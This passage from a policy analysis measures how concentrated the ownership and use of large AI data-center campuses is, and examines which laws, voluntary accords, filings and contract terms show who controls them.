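| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Operating | 1,246 | SpaceX | SpaceX (probably) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Operating | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Abilene, Texas | Operating | 824 | Blue Owl's funds (probably) | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Operating | 676 | Meta | Meta |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Operating | 340 | SpaceX | Anthropic |
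| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Planned | 1,750 | Blue Owl's funds (probably) | OpenAI |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Planned | 1,632 | Blue Owl's funds | Meta |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Planned | 1,400 | Vantage | OpenAI |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Planned | 988 | Blackstone's funds (probably) | OpenAI |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Planned | 902 | Vantage | OpenAI |
| Milam County, Texas | Planned | 857 | SoftBank | OpenAI |

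The sample is illustrative. Its operating campuses have about a quarter of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. The table assumes that Amazon owns the buildings that house its chips at New Carlisle and that Meta owns those that house its chips at Prometheus. El Paso is missing because its 960 megawatts may include power for cooling.

SpaceX owns 38.5% of the operating capacity, Amazon 25.2%, Blue Owl's funds 20.0% and Meta 16.4%:

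38.5² + 25.2² + 20.0² + 16.4² ≈ 2,800

By main user, Anthropic has 33.4%, SpaceX 30.2%, OpenAI 20.0% and Meta 16.4%:

33.4² + 30.2² + 20.0² + 16.4² ≈ 2,700

The same method gives these results for all the campuses:

| Party counted | HHI, operating campuses | HHI, planned campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority owner of the campus | 2,800 | 3,300 |
| Owner of the chips | 2,800 | 5,100 |
| Main user | 2,700 | 6,600 |

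Across the five operating campuses, the concentration indexes for owners and users are almost equal, but they don't show which companies are largest. SpaceX is the largest owner, while Anthropic is the largest user and owns none of the campuses.

Among the planned campuses, the concentration index is twice as high for users as for owners, because OpenAI is the intended user of five campuses with four different owners. The owner index falls to 1,800 if each campus's vehicle counts as a separate owner. Ownership of the six campuses therefore looks fairly dispersed in property records, even though their intended use is very concentrated.

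The Herfindahl-Hirschman index levels mean little here because any sample with only four owners scores at least 2,500, which is already above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in US competition authorities' 2023 guidelines. OpenAI also dominates the planned campuses partly because five of the six are Stargate sites.

### How fragile the figures are

The main user of Colossus 2 is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users: Anthropic, SpaceX's AI unit and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The site had at least 440,000 chips by June 2026, and Anthropic probably rents about 100,000 of them, so SpaceX is more likely to be the main user. If Anthropic were the main user, the operating index for users would rise from 2,700 to 4,700. Dividing each campus among its users would be better, but users rarely publish how much of a campus they use.

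Ownership of the New Mexico campus is also unclear. Blue Owl is an investor, according to Converge Digest, and Cleanview names Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets as the developers. If Blue Owl's funds do not hold a majority stake, the planned index for owners drops from 3,300 to 2,200.

The capacity estimates are another source of error. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of a factor of 1.4 at Colossus 2 alone would move the operating index for owners to 2,600 or 3,100, a much larger change than the 100-point gap between owners and users.

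Mixing units or stages of construction would further distort measured concentration. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) warns that companies do not report the Stargate sites' power consistently. The Shackelford campus has 1.4 gigawatts of planned IT capacity but needs about 2 gigawatts in total. Using the larger number for that campus but not the others would raise Vantage's share of planned capacity by about five percentage points. Adding OpenAI's 8-gigawatt Ohio campus would raise the planned indexes to about 4,000 for owners and 8,100 for users, although SB Energy had not started building there by September.

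In Epoch AI's data set, "owner" means the owner of the chips, not of the buildings. Epoch AI had filled in the owner for 86 of 96 sites and the users for 71, but the investors for only 10. The data therefore allow a rough count by chip owner or user, but not by the fund that owns the building.

Some entries also conflict with other evidence about who owns or uses the chips. Epoch AI lists SoftBank as the chip owner at Milam, based on 2025 announcements, but SB Energy's later filing indicates that customers will supply the chips. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, although Anthropic did not sign its contract for the site until May 2026. Anyone using that table to study past concentration would credit Anthropic with computing power that its competitor xAI was using.

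### Whom the rules bind

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

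Under both laws, a lab that rents everything has the same basic duties as one that owns its campus. If Anthropic trains a qualifying model on chips owned by a Valor vehicle, in a building owned by SpaceX, Anthropic is responsible for the duties for that model.

The EU law applies to the campus indirectly, because the provider of a model with systemic risk must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Anthropic neither owns nor runs the machines at Colossus 1, so it would have to obtain much of that protection through its contract with SpaceX, a competitor.

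The US took a broader approach in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers of very large models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Reports on clusters had to include each one's location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in one data center joined by a fast network. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Abilene campus at about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second (at 8-bit precision), about 20 times the threshold.

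At Abilene, Oracle would have been the obvious company to file a report, because it owns and runs the machines. At Colossus 2, a Valor vehicle may have acquired some of the chips while SpaceX possesses them, so both might have had to report the same hardware. The ventures that own the Abilene and Hyperion buildings apparently own no chips, so Blue Owl's funds would probably have had nothing to report at either site, even under a rule based on possession.

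President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day before he presented Stargate at the White House. California's SB 53 does not replace the cluster reports the order required. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required cluster operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

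There is a good case for putting most duties on developers, because they know what their models can do and can change them. A fund that owns only the building has no model to test. But rules tied to models are a poor way to find computing power that no known developer is using yet, or to learn that a campus has a new user. Chip owners and operators could report this better than building owners, who may not know what hardware their tenants have installed.

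### Who joined the White House commitments

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers companies that develop and deploy advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories promise internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight.

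No outside investor with a majority, or probable majority, stake in the campus ventures signed. Blue Owl, BlackRock and Blackstone did not sign, nor did SoftBank, the majority owner of SB Energy. Meta and Nvidia signed, but Meta owns only 20% of the Hyperion and El Paso ventures, and Nvidia is only a limited partner in Valor's vehicle.

The Accord covers all the capacity in the table if each campus is assigned to its main user. If each is assigned to its majority owner, the Accord covers about 55% of the operating capacity, at SpaceX's and Meta's own campuses, and none of the planned capacity.

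An agreement about testing models loses little by omitting the landlords. The absence of Amazon and Oracle matters more, because Amazon provides the machines Anthropic uses at New Carlisle and Oracle provides those OpenAI uses at Abilene. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the agreement.

An earlier commitment, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, had a different group of first signatories: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). They promised that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the list later grew to 281 signatories, including data-center developers.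 Some campus owners may therefore have joined.

Ownership vehicles also complicate this pledge. Meta signed it, but the customer in Hyperion's power contract is Laidley, which belongs to a venture majority-owned by Blue Owl's funds. The pledge presumably covers a campus that Meta will use. But if Laidley ended the contract early, Louisiana households would be dealing with a company whose majority owner was not among the first signatories.

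### What outsiders can see

Stock-exchange filings and statements to investors are often the best evidence of who uses a campus. Anthropic's contracts for capacity at both Colossus sites appeared in SpaceX's prospectus. In March 2026, Epoch AI judged the progress of two buildings at Abilene partly by the number of cars parked next to them. In September, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer. Oracle, unlike the private venture that owns the buildings, was accountable to public shareholders.

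Rating reports can provide physical details about a campus. The Hyperion bond documents are private, but Epoch AI used S&P's report on the bonds as a source for the size of the campus.

Building permits can reveal a data center's size, cost and tenant. Data Center Map's *Stargate Milam County* gives the first building's floor area (548,950 square feet), its four data halls and an estimated cost of $470 million, and names a tenant contact at OpenAI. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*, another trade listing, identifies the tenant more precisely, as an OpenAI affiliate that leases both Milam buildings. Air permits are also useful because large sites need approval for their generators. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases its power figures for 14 future buildings on an air permit.

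A federal permit application can clarify who owns the land without naming who will use the data center. SB Energy's application, *Portsmouth Data Center*, places the company's Ohio complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal uranium site. This makes it fairly clear that, contrary to some accounts, the buildings will not stand on federal land. The application lists 19 banks and other lenders that have financed SB Energy, but it does not name OpenAI, the tenant, or Nvidia, the guarantor.

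Local land records may name only an unfamiliar company. In November 2023, Wurldwide LLC was due to buy about 1,040 acres from the city of El Paso, and the public did not know who would use the land. Meta's role became public a month later, according to Data Center Map's *Meta El Paso Campus*.

The documents needed to answer most questions about control are private, including the venture agreements, leases, management contracts, the Hyperion and El Paso bond documents, and Oracle's contract with OpenAI. Bond buyers and rating agencies see some of them under confidentiality agreements. A US-listed company generally has to file its most important contracts, but it can black out terms that it keeps confidential and does not consider material to investors. A clause on who may suspend a training run could easily qualify if it has little effect on profits.

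### A data center in an Austin neighborhood

In March 2026, SE Cosmos LLC bought a 156-acre former 3M campus in the Four Points area of Austin, Texas, that had been empty since 2019. SE Cosmos is tied to SB Energy, whose spokesperson repeatedly suggested to the local paper, Four Points News, that the company was not building a data center there. The spokesperson said the site would remain a research and development center, and its city permit was for offices and laboratories.

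SB Energy filed for its initial public offering on August 31. The paper's reporter, Haaland, found that the filing described the site as a data center dozens of times. The site was under construction as the Cosmos Technology Campus, with about 50 megawatts of IT capacity in its first phase. The tenant was a SoftBank affiliate with a 15-year lease, and the city's electric utility was upgrading its equipment to connect the site.

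Days before the filing, the spokesperson was still describing the site as a planned research center. Both descriptions could be partly true, since SoftBank's chip company Graphcore has put its US engineering headquarters there. But a neighbor who relied on the earlier statements would not have expected 50 megawatts of computing equipment.

The paper had asked SB Energy about the site many times, and the answer came from a document written for investors. Securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe its business accurately. If SB Energy had raised the money privately, as Beignet Investor did for Hyperion, neighbors might have learned of the data center only from permits and construction. The lease term and rent would probably have stayed secret.

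Even here, the disclosure mostly covered property and money. Residents learned who would rent the building, but not which models would run there or who could stop those models.

### Which contract terms would reveal most

Companies could explain most of the control over a campus by publishing a few terms, without giving prices or floor plans:

- The operator's right to suspend or end a user's access, including the grounds and the notice period.
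- The venture's reserved matters, and the votes needed to replace the property manager or sell the campus.
- The lease's limits on what the tenant may run and who else may use the space.
- Who can take over the lease and the chips after a default.

The suspension terms would probably be the most valuable, because a cloud operator can cut off a user faster and more selectively than a landlord can. SpaceX and Anthropic's 90-day notice period shows how informative one such term can be. A current list of chip owners and users would make the terms more useful, because readers need to know whose work a suspension clause affects.

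Companies have reasons for secrecy. If Oracle published the rents it pays, other landlords could ask for the same, and customers could estimate its profit margin. Landowners may raise their price if they learn too early who is buying, which is one reason to buy through a company like Wurldwide. A lab's orders for space can show competitors when it plans to expand. Detailed plans of power and cooling systems could also help an attacker, and Iran has already struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE.

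These arguments are strong for prices, unannounced sites and building plans, but weaker for a list of reserved matters or the length of a notice period. SpaceX has disclosed its notice period with Anthropic, and KBRA has described Oracle's right to sublet in Michigan, with no obvious harm to either company.

The best argument for keeping suspension terms private is that publishing them would show outsiders where to apply pressure. If a published contract let Oracle suspend OpenAI at short notice over a security threat, a hostile government or a litigant would know which company to approach and what to allege. Reporting the terms confidentially to a regulator would reduce that risk. Under the 2023 order, companies reported their clusters to the federal government rather than the public, and they could report contract terms the same way. Officials would then know who could stop a training run,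 but neighbors and independent researchers would not.
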